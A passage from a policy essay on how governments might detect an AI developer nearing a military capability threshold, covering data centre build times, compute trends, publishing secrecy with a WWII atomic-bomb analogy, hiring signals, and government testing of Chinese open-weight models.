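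| Fitting out a finished hall (part of those 2 years) | about 5 months | cooling and power equipment in satellite images |
| Installing delivered chips | a few weeks to 3 months | chip sales in filings, shipments in customs records |
| Training run | about 4 to 6 months in 2026 | almost nothing |
| Finished model to release | a few weeks to several months | test results, if the developer shares them |

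Nvidia, the largest seller of AI chips, commits money to its suppliers long before it has chips to sell. According to secwatch.observer's *Nvidia Q3 FY27 revenue $115.8B, up 103% YoY* (2026), those commitments rose from $279 billion to $390 billion in one quarter. The products Nvidia sold that quarter cost about $29 billion to make. At that rate, $390 billion would cover more than three years of production, or about a year and a half if production costs keep growing by 20 percent a quarter, as revenue did.

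Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026) puts the time to build a gigawatt data centre at 2.1 years. A data centre of that size uses as much electricity as roughly a million American homes. The build time includes any wait for electricity after construction begins, but not time spent queuing for a grid connection beforehand. Uptime Intelligence's *Giant data centers* (2026) reports that some of the largest sites proposed in early 2026 would avoid the grid by generating all their own power.

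Cooling equipment reveals the most about a site's size. Chips turn nearly all the electricity they use into heat, so a big site needs chillers or cooling towers that a satellite can photograph. For Meta's Prometheus site in Ohio, Epoch AI combined images of the cooling equipment with land use maps and permits for gas turbines, according to beSpacific's *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters*. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) reports that such estimates of the power available to the computers are within a factor of 1.4 of the true value about 80 percent of the time.

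Nobody can photograph a training run, so the duration in the table comes from extrapolating two trends. Epoch AI expects the longest runs to reach nine months around 2027, while its *Compute scaling may slow once training durations reach their limits* projects that they will reach a year around 2029. Both forecasts assume that runs get 1.4 times longer every year, which would put the longest at between four and six and a half months in 2026.

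A two-year construction project followed by a five-month training run gives about 30 months of lead time. A government that needs seven months to notice, confirm, decide and act, as in the earlier example, would have almost two years to spare. But some companies build much faster. xAI's *Our gigafactory of compute* reports that Colossus 1, a data centre in Memphis, took 122 days to build, although outsiders had estimated 24 months. Meta has halved its building time by putting chips in large tents, according to neonvagabond.xyz's *These Data Centers Are Getting Really, Really Big*. A company can also start training before a site is complete. Colossus 2, xAI's next site, had no working chips at the end of February 2025 and the equivalent of 280,000 Nvidia H100s by mid-October. (An H100 equivalent is the peak computing power of one H100, a common AI chip.) Eight months of building and five of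 training would leave the same government six months to spare.

Forecasts based on this kind of evidence have been more accurate about the size of data centres than about when they would be ready. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* (November 2025) predicted that Colossus 2 would have 1.4 million H100 equivalents in 2026, and a year later the estimate was 1.5 million. The site was supposed to reach a gigawatt in February 2026, but in April it had only 560,000 H100 equivalents. The completion date of Microsoft's Fairwater site in Wisconsin has slipped from September 2027 to the spring of 2028. Two delays are weak evidence of a pattern, but a late data centre does give a government more time than it expected.

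### How fast capacity and spending are growing

Epoch AI's current estimates of the main trends are:

| Measure | Growth per year | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| Compute used to train leading language models | 5 times | 5.2 months |
| Computing capacity of the largest single site | 3.3 times | 7 months |
| Computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter | 2.5 times | 9 months |
| Power capacity of the largest single site | 2.3 times | 10 months |

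Training compute has grown faster than the supply of chips partly because the leading developers have taken a larger share of the chips and run them for longer, and neither trend can continue indefinitely. The figure for training compute is also less current than it looks, since Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) reports little data on closed models after early 2025. The largest training run on record is still xAI's Grok 4, at about 5 × 10²⁶ operations, according to Epoch AI.

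Colossus 2 is the largest known data centre by computing capacity. Epoch AI expects no other site to exceed it by much until the second half of 2027, when sites more than twice as large should start to open. Training runs could still grow beyond the capacity of any single site before then, because developers can train one model across several sites, as they did for Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-4.5.

Nvidia reported revenue of $115.8 billion for the quarter ended 25 October 2026, up 103 percent from a year earlier, and $107.6 billion of it came from data centres. Nvidia's revenue doesn't include the growing part of the chip supply that comes from other companies. Broadcom shipped about 800,000 of Google's own AI chips in the third quarter, with as much computing power as two million H100s and twice as much as the previous quarter's shipments, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*.

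Anthropic's filing for its share sale lists $895.4 billion in commitments to buy and lease. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Discloses $895.4 Billion in Commitments, $16.96 Billion Q3 Revenue* (2026) adds that this total excludes another $150 billion to $175 billion in estimated compute payments. Epoch AI estimated in 2025 that a data centre costs $44 billion per gigawatt of server power. At that price, $895 billion would pay for about 20 gigawatts, roughly 20 times the capacity of the largest site in use today. This estimate is rough because the commitments are long-term and include leases. But the commitments are a very early sign, since a company can sign a contract before anyone clears the land.

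### From a power supply to a training run

An analyst who knows a site's power supply can estimate how large a model its owner could train. The calculation is

$$C = \frac{P}{o \times w} \times s \times r \times u \times T$$

where *C* is the number of training operations. Take a site with a total power supply (*P*) of one gigawatt:

1. Some of the power goes to cooling and other overheads. If the site needs 1.3 watts for every watt that reaches the computers (*o*), 769 megawatts remain for computing.
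2. Colossus 2 uses about 630 watts per H100 equivalent (*w*), which is 946 megawatts divided by 1.5 million. At that efficiency the new site would have 1.22 million H100 equivalents.
3. Suppose the owner uses the whole site for one training run, so the share (*s*) is 1.
4. An H100 can do 1.979 × 10¹⁵ operations per second (*r*) at 8-bit precision, a coarse but fast way of storing numbers.
5. Chips spend much of their time waiting for data, so assume they average 30 percent of that speed (*u*).
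6. The run lasts 150 days, or about 13 million seconds (*T*).

The result is about 9 × 10²⁷ operations, nearly 20 times as many as Grok 4 needed. Each assumption could be wrong, though, and together they matter a great deal:

| Assumption | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Watts supplied per watt of computing | 1.4 | 1.3 | 1.2 |
| Watts per H100 equivalent | 1,130 | 630 | 440 |
| H100 equivalents on the site | 630,000 | 1.22 million | 1.89 million |
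| Share of the site used for the run | half | all | all |
| Average speed as a share of peak | 20% | 30% | 40% |
| Length of the run | 90 days | 150 days | 270 days |
| Training operations | 1 × 10²⁷ | 9 × 10²⁷ | 3.5 × 10²⁸ |

The high result is about 36 times the low one. The choice of chip accounts for a factor of 2.6. The 1,130 watts follows from Epoch AI's figures for Amazon's New Carlisle site when it is finished, and the 440 watts from its figures for Meta's planned Hyperion site. As a rough check, Colossus 1 has more than 300 megawatts, according to IDC's *Anthropic, SpaceXAI, and the New Compute Race in AI* (2026), and about 280,000 H100 equivalents, or roughly 770 watts each if its overhead is 1.4.

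Even the low result is about twice the figure for Grok 4, so the analyst can conclude that the owner of a gigawatt site could train a very large model. But the analyst can't tell from a photograph of the site's roof how good that model would be at any particular task. In September, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1 scored 166 and 164 on Epoch AI's general capability index, yet Astra set a record in mathematics while Fable was ahead in software engineering. Such differences in strengths could decide whether a model comes close to the threshold for weapons design or for network intrusion.

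*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026) lists compute and investment among the inputs that are useful for forecasting AI. That is reasonable for the general pace of AI, because larger training runs have consistently produced better models. But a warning about a military threshold has to be about a specific ability, and compute is weak evidence about specific abilities.

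Expert labour in bulk is a partial exception, because an army can't run a million AI programmers without enough chips for every copy. Network intrusion needs far less computing power. GPT-6.2 Astra's typical run on the UK's hardest simulated network cost $168, so a state that had the model could use it for intrusion without a data centre that anyone would notice.

### Why most new data centres are false alarms

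Companies would be building data centres on a huge scale even if no military threshold were near. At the end of 2025 the five developers with the most compute probably used less than half of the world's supply, and OpenAI used only 10 to 15 percent. Much of the rest went to cloud customers, smaller developers and systems that choose which posts and advertisements people see. Such systems used about half of Meta's AI chips, according to outside estimates from mid-2025. An analyst who assumes that every large site is used to train frontier models will therefore often be wrong.

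The leading developers also need chips to serve customers. Anthropic's annualised revenue rose from $9 billion to $30 billion in the first quarter of 2026, and in May it agreed to rent all of Colossus 1 and part of Colossus 2. A company growing that fast needs more computing power whether or not its next model is dangerous.

Some investment is a bet on demand that does not exist yet. When Anthropic announced in November 2025 that it would invest $50 billion in infrastructure, it had less than $9 billion in annualised revenue. Epoch AI traced nearly $50 billion of debt behind the project, and lenders arranged much of it before revenue rose sharply. The investment looks good so far, but lenders were betting on sales. Customers will pay a lot for a model that writes software, even if it has no military use that the previous model lacked.

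Announcements are weaker evidence than construction. In August 2025 SynMax, a satellite monitoring company, found that nobody had cleared any land for a planned $25 billion campus in Shackelford County, Texas, though the developers hoped to deliver it in the second half of 2026. Epoch AI now lists an OpenAI site in the same county, with its first computing capacity due in January 2027. If this is the same project, it was real but behind schedule. An analyst should wait until work starts on a site before counting its capacity, but shouldn't remove the site from the list just because work hasn't started.

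Share prices are an even worse guide to capability. The Next Web reported that the Nasdaq Composite, an index with many technology companies, fell 5.5 percent on 5 November 2026 in the biggest AI sell-off in months. According to Reuters, investors were worried about financing, returns on AI spending, and whether the Democrats' victory in the midterm elections would slow data centre construction. The worry about financing had some basis, since Epoch AI's *AI data centers* had projected in June that capital spending by Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle would overtake the cash from their operations in the third quarter.

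None of these worries was about what the models could do. On the day of the sell-off, METR published its estimate that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before, and Nvidia reported record results 12 days later. An official who took the fall in shares as a sign that AI had stalled would have relaxed at the wrong time. Expensive financing could eventually slow progress, but mostly through its effect on data centres that companies have not yet started to build.

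### Progress that needs no new buildings

Better algorithms let a developer train an equally capable model with less compute. Algorithmic efficiency doubles every six to 12 months, according to the Longterm Wiki's summary of Epoch AI's research. At that rate, a developer with a fixed stock of chips could do after one year what would have taken two to four times as many chips at the start. In a recent example, an observer of compute would have missed the acceleration described in METR's study of Anthropic, since METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause it.

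Running a model also gets cheaper. Epoch AI found that the price of a given level of performance fell more than tenfold between April 2023 and March 2025. In the year to November 2026, the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold, while its raw computing capacity grew 2.6-fold. Counting only chips would have missed more than half of the increase in the supply of AI labour, which is what matters for expert labour in bulk.

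A model can also do better on a problem by reasoning for longer before answering, which takes more compute during use but not necessarily a larger training run. In AISI's tests, Claude Mythos Preview's results were still improving at the limit of 100 million tokens. A military that cared about one target could pay for a much longer attempt than any ordinary customer would.

The most abrupt change would be a company moving existing chips from serving customers to research. If it put 500,000 H100 equivalents into a training run for 150 days, at 30 percent of peak speed, they could perform nearly 4 × 10²⁷ operations, almost eight times the Grok 4 figure. Satellite images would not show the move. It could also be very quick, since OpenAI reassigned most of the computing power it took away from Astra within a week in August.

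Contracts between companies can also let computing power change hands quickly. SpaceX, which now owns xAI, says in a filing quoted by Willison (2026) that it can train Grok 5 at Colossus 2 while it rents capacity there and at Colossus 1 to Anthropic. Either side can end the agreements with 90 days' notice, so SpaceX could get back a very large block of chips in three months, whereas a new gigawatt site usually takes two years.

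If a developer moves chips from serving customers to other work, customers might notice before analysts of satellite images do, because the developer may suddenly limit how much they can use its models. Such limits are weak evidence, because they usually come when demand has risen. The hourly price of renting an AI chip rose by about 30 percent in early 2026, and Epoch AI attributes the chip shortage mainly to the growth of Anthropic and OpenAI.

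### Compute thresholds in law

Some laws use training compute to decide which developers must report to a government. California's SB 53 sets its threshold at 10²⁶ operations. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations poses a systemic risk, and the developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of learning that a model will pass that threshold.

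Passing either threshold no longer indicates anything unusual. The gigawatt site in the middle case above would reach the Californian threshold in 38 hours and the European one in less than four. By June 2025 Epoch AI had identified more than 30 publicly announced models above 10²⁵ operations. Such counts miss models that are unannounced or whose compute can't be estimated, and Epoch AI thinks that for thresholds far below the frontier the true number could easily be four times its projection.

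Raising the thresholds would make them more selective, but they would also miss more of the dangerous models. If algorithmic efficiency doubles every six to 12 months, then after about 20 to 40 months a developer could use 10²⁵ operations to match a model that took 10²⁶, and would be well below California's threshold. The thresholds also exclude the computing used for long reasoning when people use the model.

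Computing power and investment are still an easy way to decide which developers to question. A developer knows roughly how large a training run will be before it starts, so requiring developers to report their plans can give a government several months' notice of the finished model. President Biden's 2023 executive order, which went further than current American law, directed the government to require reports on planned training runs above 10²⁶ operations, and on the location and total power of any computing cluster capable of more than 10²⁰ operations per second. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. A new version could also require companies to report when they move a large share of their chips from serving customers to training, which outsiders have almost no way of seeing.

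## What do hiring, publishing and secrecy at developers reveal?

A developer also leaves traces in scientific journals, job advertisements and government contracts. Analysts searched such traces for signs of secret weapons programmes long before AI. In the Second World War, a Soviet physicist used them to reach a correct conclusion about the American atomic bomb programme, while the Allies badly misjudged the German one.

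### The missing fission papers

In early 1942 Georgy Flyorov, a nuclear physicist before the war, was a lieutenant in a Soviet air reconnaissance squadron. In his spare moments he still tried to follow research on uranium. According to the encyclopedia entry *Flerov, Georgii Nikolaevich*, he noticed that foreign publications had stopped carrying articles on the subject, which had appeared regularly before the war. He concluded that other countries had made the work secret because they were building an atomic bomb. In April he wrote to Stalin to urge the Soviet Union to resume its own research.

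He was right about the American project, although physicists had begun withholding papers before there was much of a project to hide. Weart describes in *Scientists with a secret* how the papers stopped appearing. In 1939 the physicist Leo Szilard tried to persuade colleagues in America, Britain and France to hold back results on chain reactions, but a group in Paris published anyway. British, French and German scientists stopped publishing after war broke out that September. The Americans continued until mid-1940, when the physicist Gregory Breit persuaded journal editors to send fission papers to a committee of scientists before printing them. The government had no part in this, and its uranium committee was almost inactive that spring. The physicists were mainly afraid of helping Germany.

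Flyorov's reasoning also had a gap, because American physicists might have left fission for other war work, as most Soviet ones had in 1941. Moscow already had better evidence. *David Holloway's Interview*, published by the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History, says that in October 1941 a spy passed Moscow a British report judging a bomb feasible. Nobody acted on it, partly because the German army was approaching the city and partly because Lavrentiy Beria, the head of the secret police, suspected a trap. Stalin ordered a small project in September 1942, after further intelligence about German work. The official responsible for science later recalled that Flyorov's letters were an essential factor, but the museum's profile *Georgy Flerov* says it is unclear whether Stalin ever saw the one addressed to him.

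### The German bomb the Allies expected

The Allies feared that Germany was ahead because fission had been discovered there and Werner Heisenberg, one of the world's leading physicists, had stayed. According to the museum's *Alsos Mission* (2014), many believed Germany might have a lead of up to two years. Without firm evidence otherwise, they assumed that the best German scientists were working on a bomb with the full capacity of German industry behind them.

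There was physical evidence too. Germany had seized about 1,200 tons of uranium ore in Belgium and was accumulating heavy water. An article in The New York Review of Books recalls that nobody could think of any use for heavy water except a uranium chain reaction. The heavy water showed that Germany had a project, but Germany was relying on it because its scientists had wrongly concluded that carbon would not work in a reactor. Szilard and his allies had kept the American measurement that would have corrected them out of print.

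By the end of 1942 the Germans had decided that a bomb was unlikely to succeed. The Allies took almost two years to find out. Their Alsos mission, a team of soldiers and scientists, followed the advancing armies through Italy, France and Germany, questioning physicists and seizing documents. In November 1944 its scientific head, Samuel Goudsmit, concluded that Germany had no atomic bomb and was unlikely to get one in a reasonable time, according to *The Race for the Bomb*. A British spy may have reported the German decision in 1942, but the conference abstract *Did the Allies Know in 1942 About Nazi Germany's Poor Prospects* calls the documentation for this thin.

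American secrecy made the problem worse. Ordinary military intelligence officers could not learn anything about atomic energy, so they could not judge how far the Germans had got. The same could happen with AI if the few officials who know what an American laboratory has achieved are not allowed to tell the analysts who study its rivals.

Flyorov knew how often papers on fission normally appeared, so he could see that something had changed. The Allies had much less to compare with, because German scientists had stopped publishing on anything of military interest when the war began. They reasoned instead from what Germany was able to attempt. Flyorov inferred only that a project existed. The Allies were right about that too, since Germany had a project with perhaps 1,000 people, but they were wrong about how far it had got. Missing papers can be good evidence of an attempt to build something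 but are very poor evidence of success.

Someone also has to take the signal seriously. German physicists had the same chance as Flyorov to notice the gap in American journals, yet those interned in England reacted with disbelief when they heard about Hiroshima. Heisenberg suggested that some dilettante had bluffed the Americans, according to the blog post *What did the Nazis know about the Manhattan Project* (2013). American experts also underestimated their next rival. They put the earliest probable date for a Soviet bomb at 1953, which Houghton notes was wrong by almost four years.

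### What AI developers have stopped publishing

For AI developers, the closest equivalent to Flyorov's count of papers is a yearly scorecard. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 companies on 100 indicators of what they disclose about their main models. The average score was 37 in 2023, 58 in 2024 and 40 in 2025. Companies were most secretive about training data, training compute, and how people use the models after release.

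This looks like a smaller version of what Flyorov saw, but part of the fall comes from changes in how the index was put together. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) explains that the 2025 edition made several indicators harder to satisfy. It also added companies, including xAI and Midjourney, which tied for the lowest score at 14. In 2024 the companies wrote their own reports, which disclosed a good deal of new information, but in 2025 the researchers had to compile the information on six companies themselves.

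Secrecy also increased most at companies where a military explanation would not predict it. Mistral's transparency score fell by 37 points and Meta's by 29, though neither company was leading the field. OpenAI's fell by 14, Google's by six and Anthropic's by only five, and four months later Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview. An analyst who raised the alarm whenever a company stopped disclosing its training compute would have flagged AI21 Labs in 2025, although the model it had reported on in 2024 was trained with 6 × 10²³ operations, about one eight-hundredth of the figure for Grok 4.

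Competition explains much of the silence. When OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, it withheld the model's size, training compute and training method, citing both competition and safety. That October, Stanford HAI's *Introducing The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2023) reported that companies in the field were becoming less open. Lawsuits are another reason for secrecy, at least about training data. Anthropic paid $1.5 billion to settle a copyright case, and a company that lists its sources may be giving evidence to future plaintiffs. A company preparing to sell shares also has to be careful about what it says in public, although the sale forces it to disclose things it would otherwise keep private, as Anthropic did in its filing.

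Even companies that give their models away withhold details of how they trained them. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) examined 16 notable open releases and found that none included the information about training data that the standard definition of open source requires.

Developers still publish results, especially impressive ones such as OpenAI's topology papers of December 2026. They usually leave out the methods, and the redactions in METR's study of Anthropic fit this pattern, so a general lack of technical detail is normal. A gap in a regular series of results would be more like what Flyorov noticed. If a company had published cyber range scores with every model for two years and then released one without them, an official would have good reason to ask why.

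### Why silence is weak evidence once it is normal

The invented percentages below illustrate how much the baseline matters. Suppose an analyst thinks there is a 10 percent chance that a developer is near a military threshold, and then learns that the developer publishes no technical details.

| | Silent if near the threshold | Silent if not | Likelihood ratio | Chance it is near, given silence |
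|---|---|---|---|---|
| Most developers publish | 90% | 10% | 9 | 50% |
| Most developers are silent | 95% | 80% | 1.2 | 12% |

In the first case, silence raises the chance that a developer is near the threshold from 10 percent to 50. In the second, it raises the chance only to about 12 percent, because out of 1,000 such developers 815 would be silent and only 95 of those would be near the threshold. Near-threshold developers are more secretive in the second case than in the first, but other developers are more secretive too.

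Openness is now the more informative sign. Under the numbers in the second row, a developer that publishes everything has less than a 3 percent chance of being near the threshold. That is reassuring only if the developer is open about all its models, because it could describe last year's model in detail and never mention the one its staff are using.

*Preserving Security in a World with Powerful AI* (Generous, Cook and Pruet, 2025), a paper from Los Alamos National Laboratory, warns that an absence of public breakthroughs "should not provide comfort", because other countries would keep secret any that gave them an advantage. It argues that the American weapons laboratories should set large numbers of AI agents to work on military problems, since nobody has a theory that predicts what 100,000 agents would find. This would give analysts the baseline they lack for what such agents can discover,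 but Los Alamos is one of the laboratories that would receive money for the work.

### Job advertisements, moves and departures

Job advertisements are public and can appear early, because a company has to find people before they can do the work. But they are hard to interpret, because companies growing as fast as AI developers advertise for almost everything.

A company that advertises for staff with security clearances usually wants government customers. The share of its posts that require clearance is a better measure of its focus on defence than the number, which can rise just because the company is growing. If a company grows from 1,000 employees to 3,000 and its cleared staff from 10 to 30, the number triples but the share stays at 1%.

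Developers often hire weapons experts to make their models safer, though the advertisements can sound alarming. In March 2026 Anthropic advertised for a specialist in chemical weapons and explosives to help prevent misuse of its models. Any developer whose safety framework covers such weapons needs people who can tell a dangerous answer from a harmless one. The advertisement suggests that Anthropic takes the possibility of misuse seriously, but its published framework already showed that.

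Job advertisements for people who write training material may be more useful. Developers pay specialists to write problems and grade answers, often through contractors such as Turing and Mercor, which Wan and colleagues mention as new entrants. If a contractor suddenly wanted hundreds of people with experience of taking over defended computer networks, some developer would probably be about to train a model on that skill. The developer might only want a better product for security companies, but the model would learn the same skill. A request for experts in submarine acoustics would be more suspicious, because few ordinary customers need them.

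Moves between laboratories and defence agencies are frequent enough that a single one means little. In June 2025 the US Army made four technology executives lieutenant colonels in its reserve, including OpenAI's chief product officer and Meta's chief technology officer. Author lists can also reveal a move. Jason Pruet is listed as a guest scientist on the November 2025 Los Alamos paper, and appears to be the Pruet listed first on OpenAI's 2026 paper about AI and international security. A company that writes about undersea sensing needs someone who understands it, so hiring such a person is weak evidence of what its models can do.

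Some appointments are made to meet legal requirements. On 9 September 2026 Paul Christiano, a safety researcher who has advised the US government on AI, joined the board of OpenAI's nonprofit foundation. *OpenAI Report Card*, a campaign page critical of the company, notes that an agreement with California's attorney general required the foundation to add a director from outside the company's own board by late October. An analyst unaware of this could easily have linked the appointment to OpenAI's announcement, shortly before, that one of its models had reached the company's highest danger level for cybersecurity. The same page says that public anger over the Hugging Face break-in may have influenced the timing.

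Sudden departures are even harder to interpret. When OpenAI's board dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman, in November 2023, Reuters reported within days that researchers had written to the board about a powerful discovery known as Q*. Many people concluded that the discovery had led to the dismissal. The law firm that investigated for OpenAI found that trust between Altman and the board had broken down, and that concerns about safety or the pace of development were not the cause. The advance was real, and OpenAI released it in September 2024 as o1, its first reasoning model. People who suspected a breakthrough were therefore right, but they inferred it from a dismissal that had other causes, so the case is not a reason to treat departures as evidence of a breakthrough.

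Researchers also leave for money. In the summer of 2025 Meta offered very large pay packages to staff at OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, and some accepted. It would be more worrying if several specialists in one subject left for a government laboratory and published nothing afterwards.

### Tighter security and classified contracts

Developers have strong commercial reasons to guard their models, because a thief who copies one gets the result of an enormous investment for almost nothing. In July 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had restricted staff access to sensitive projects, added fingerprint checks and put some of its technology on isolated computers. OpenAI had sped up this work after the Chinese company DeepSeek released a competing model in January. OpenAI accused DeepSeek of building that model by copying from OpenAI's own. These commercial concerns are enough to explain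 the security measures, even if OpenAI's models had gained no new ability.

Companies sometimes tie their security to what a model can do. In May 2025 Anthropic strengthened its protection against theft because it could not rule out that Claude Opus 4 would help people make weapons. It announced the change on the day it released the model, so outsiders got no advance notice. OpenAI also restricted Astra in August 2026 in response to an ability.

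Defence contracts are easier to see, at least when the customer announces them. In the summer of 2025 the US Defense Department made agreements worth up to $200 million each with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI. All four received the same ceiling within about a month, so the contracts did not distinguish one developer from another. The ceiling was also less than 1 percent of Anthropic's annualised revenue as of spring 2026, so defence hardly drove its research.

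Changes in such contracts can have political causes. In February 2026 the department broke with Anthropic, which had refused to allow its models' use for mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. OpenAI announced an agreement to supply models for classified networks almost immediately. Neither company's models had changed that week. An analyst could learn from the episode which models the military would be able to use, but almost nothing about whether any of them had crossed a threshold.

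A contract that is itself classified might be much more revealing, but outsiders would probably not see it. They might notice indirect signs, such as a new office near a military base or a group of employees who can no longer say what they work on, though a normal commercial contract for classified work would produce the same signs.

### When companies advertise danger

Companies may hide their progress, but they also have reasons to exaggerate it. A model that sounds dangerous also sounds powerful, which attracts customers and investors. Talk of danger can also help an established company argue for rules that smaller rivals would struggle to meet.

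In February 2019 OpenAI withheld the full version of GPT-2 because it feared malicious use. Critics accused the company of seeking publicity. OpenAI described the decision as an experiment in responsible disclosure, released the model in stages, and published the full version that November after finding no strong evidence of misuse. GPT-2 had a time horizon of two seconds, and an official who had treated the original decision as a military warning would have been seven years early. Even so, the practice of checking models for danger before release proved useful.

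Restricted releases are now common enough to deserve the same caution. PYMNTS's *Anthropic's Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model* (2026) reported in November that OpenAI had limited its cybersecurity model to vetted users in the same week that a competitor topped a prominent ranking. Critics made a similar complaint about the restricted release of Mythos. The companies reply that restricting a release gives defenders time to repair their systems, and that keeping quiet about a dangerous ability would be worse.

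Both sides can be right about the same announcement, because a company that sincerely believes its model is dangerous will still choose the most flattering way to say so. An analyst needs some sign that the company would have behaved differently if the claim were false. Turning away paying customers costs money, though the cost is smaller if scarcity makes the product more desirable. A false statement in a securities filing can lead to lawsuits. Outsiders can check some results, such as the factors of an RSA number, without trusting the company.

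Dismissing every warning as marketing would also be a mistake. Beria distrusted the British bomb report, which was accurate, partly because his spies' information seemed too good. His doubts helped delay the Soviet Union by almost a year. An official who doubts a company today can ask for a test.

### How early these signs come

Flyorov wrote to Stalin in April 1942, 39 months before the United States tested its first bomb in July 1945. The American silence had begun five years before the test. Even 39 months of warning might not have been enough. The crash programme that Stalin started after Hiroshima took four years, according to a review of Holloway's history in The New York Review of Books, and it had the help of stolen American designs.

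The interval was long because physicists understood the danger, and so had something to hide, while they were still measuring neutrons, years before anyone had built the factories to produce enough uranium-235 or plutonium for a weapon. AI developers usually have nothing to hide until they test a finished model. Even an outsider who noticed the restrictions on Astra immediately would have learned of the ability only after it existed, and could only have prepared for its use.

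Hiring can be a much earlier sign. Suppose a developer advertises in January for specialists in network intrusion. They start in April and spend six months writing training problems, and the developer then trains a model for five months. By the following March, 14 months after the advertisement, the model can break into networks. A government that needed seven months to respond would have seven to spare if it started when the advertisement appeared. Few governments would act that soon, because the same advertisement could lead to a better product for security companies, a failed experiment or nothing at all.

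## What can be seen when the developer is in a rival state?

A government that sees a worrying sign at one of its own companies can ask for a test, question the staff, or pass a law that requires the company to answer questions. It can do none of this with a company in a rival state. American officials who want to know what Chinese models can do must rely on the models that Chinese developers release, on indirect evidence such as buildings and contracts, and on whatever spies can find out.

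The United States has good reason to look for these signs in China. According to The Cipher Brief, the US intelligence agencies' March 2026 threat assessment called China "the most capable competitor in this field" and said it aims to replace the United States as the leading AI power by 2030.

China's public records are little help in spotting a militarily significant AI system. Since August 2023, developers there have had to register chatbots and similar services with the government, which publishes a list of them. The rules cover services for the public, so a model that a company or military laboratory uses only internally does not have to be listed.

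### What China can see of American developers

Chinese analysts have an easier job in some ways. They can read the same safety frameworks, technical reports, securities filings and building permits as the American public. They could also read OpenAI's August 2026 warning about Astra as soon as it came out, and METR's study of Anthropic, though not the evidence that Anthropic removed.

China knows a good deal about American AI companies but has more difficulty examining their models. The strongest American models have closed weights, so the numbers that make up the trained model stay on the developer's servers. OpenAI and Anthropic don't sell access in China, so a Chinese tester has to go through a middleman or a disguised account. Even then, the developer can see the test questions, and its safeguards may block the ones about hacking. The United States can examine many Chinese models much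 more closely.

### Testing the models that Chinese developers release

Several leading Chinese developers publish the weights of their models, so anyone can download and run them. For CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the American government's testing body, downloaded the model from Hugging Face, ran it on its own servers, and reproduced two of Z.ai's published results to check that the set-up worked. Z.ai could not see the questions, block the test or substitute a different model.

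CAISI combines results from many tests into one scale, on which 400 extra points multiply a model's odds of solving a task by ten. For a model of ability *a* and a task of difficulty *d*, that corresponds to a chance of success of

$$p = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{(d-a)/400}}$$

A model whose ability equals a task's difficulty succeeds half the time, and one that is 400 points stronger succeeds 10 times out of 11. On this scale, GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, was about level with OpenAI's GPT-5.2 from December 2025. In hacking, it was about level with Claude Opus 4.6 from February 2026.

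Z.ai placed its model's coding ability between that of Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8, but CAISI found it significantly weaker than even Opus 4.6 on a private software test that CAISI had written. CAISI also rated DeepSeek's V4 Pro lower than its developer did. The Decoder reports that DeepSeek compared the model to Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, while CAISI put it closer to GPT-5, which was eight months older.

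Britain's AI Security Institute ran its own tests and reached a similar result, which is useful because an American agency might be expected to find American models ahead. The institute's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* found GLM-5.2 level with Opus 4.6 on short hacking tasks and with the older Opus 4.5 on simulated networks. Others can check both agencies' results because the model can be downloaded.

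Such tests can quickly correct a first impression. The Beijing company Moonshot AI launched Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026. Four days later, analysts said that it could narrow the gap with the United States within "weeks", according to Shen (2026), in *Why China’s open-weight AI model Kimi K3 is sparking anxiety*. On 23 July the two agencies published their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). Kimi K3 tried to write exploits for 41 known flaws in the Chrome browser's JavaScript engine but never managed to run its own code on the target. The best American models did so for 20 of the 41 on average. The overall scores on this test were 32.2 percent for Kimi K3 and 76.2 percent for the top American models, according to Shen (2026), in *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows*.

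Kimi K3's result on The Last Ones, the 32-step attack on a simulated company network, was more worrying. The model reached step 17 on average, against 28.5 for the best American models, but it finished the attack in one of ten attempts. The first model to finish it, Claude Mythos Preview, had done so only three months earlier. The agencies could run only a few tests because Kimi K3's weights were not yet public. An official could have cited the two results to support opposite conclusions.

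Testing a model's released weights shows the minimum ability available to the rival state. If the model has an ability, China's armed forces can have it too, because they can download the same file and remove its safeguards. Outsiders can also test how useful the model would be to an attacker. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* summarises an October test in which GLM-5.3, another Chinese model, turned security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks before users had received the fixes. But a low score doesn't show that the developer's unreleased models lack the ability.

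### How many months behind?

Analysts usually estimate the gap between Chinese and American models by finding the first American model to reach a Chinese model's score and counting the time between the two.

Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, measured how far open-weight models lagged on 3 December, using an index from the testing firm Artificial Analysis. The best open-weight model, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, scored 337, a level that Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 93 days earlier. The gap had been 64 days when Moonshot published the weights on 4 November. It grew although neither model changed, because a gap measured this way grows by one day every day until somebody releases a better open model. Moonshot had also offered the model as a service 12 days before it published the weights, when the gap was about 52 days.

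Chinese models have been an average of seven months behind since 2023 on Epoch AI's own capability index. Epoch AI finds a smaller gap of four months between the best open and closed models since January 2026, but that comparison covers a different period and isn't limited to Chinese models. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* puts GLM-5.3 further behind on hacking alone.

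| Source | What it compares | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | Chinese and American models, average since 2023 | 7 months (range 4 to 14) |
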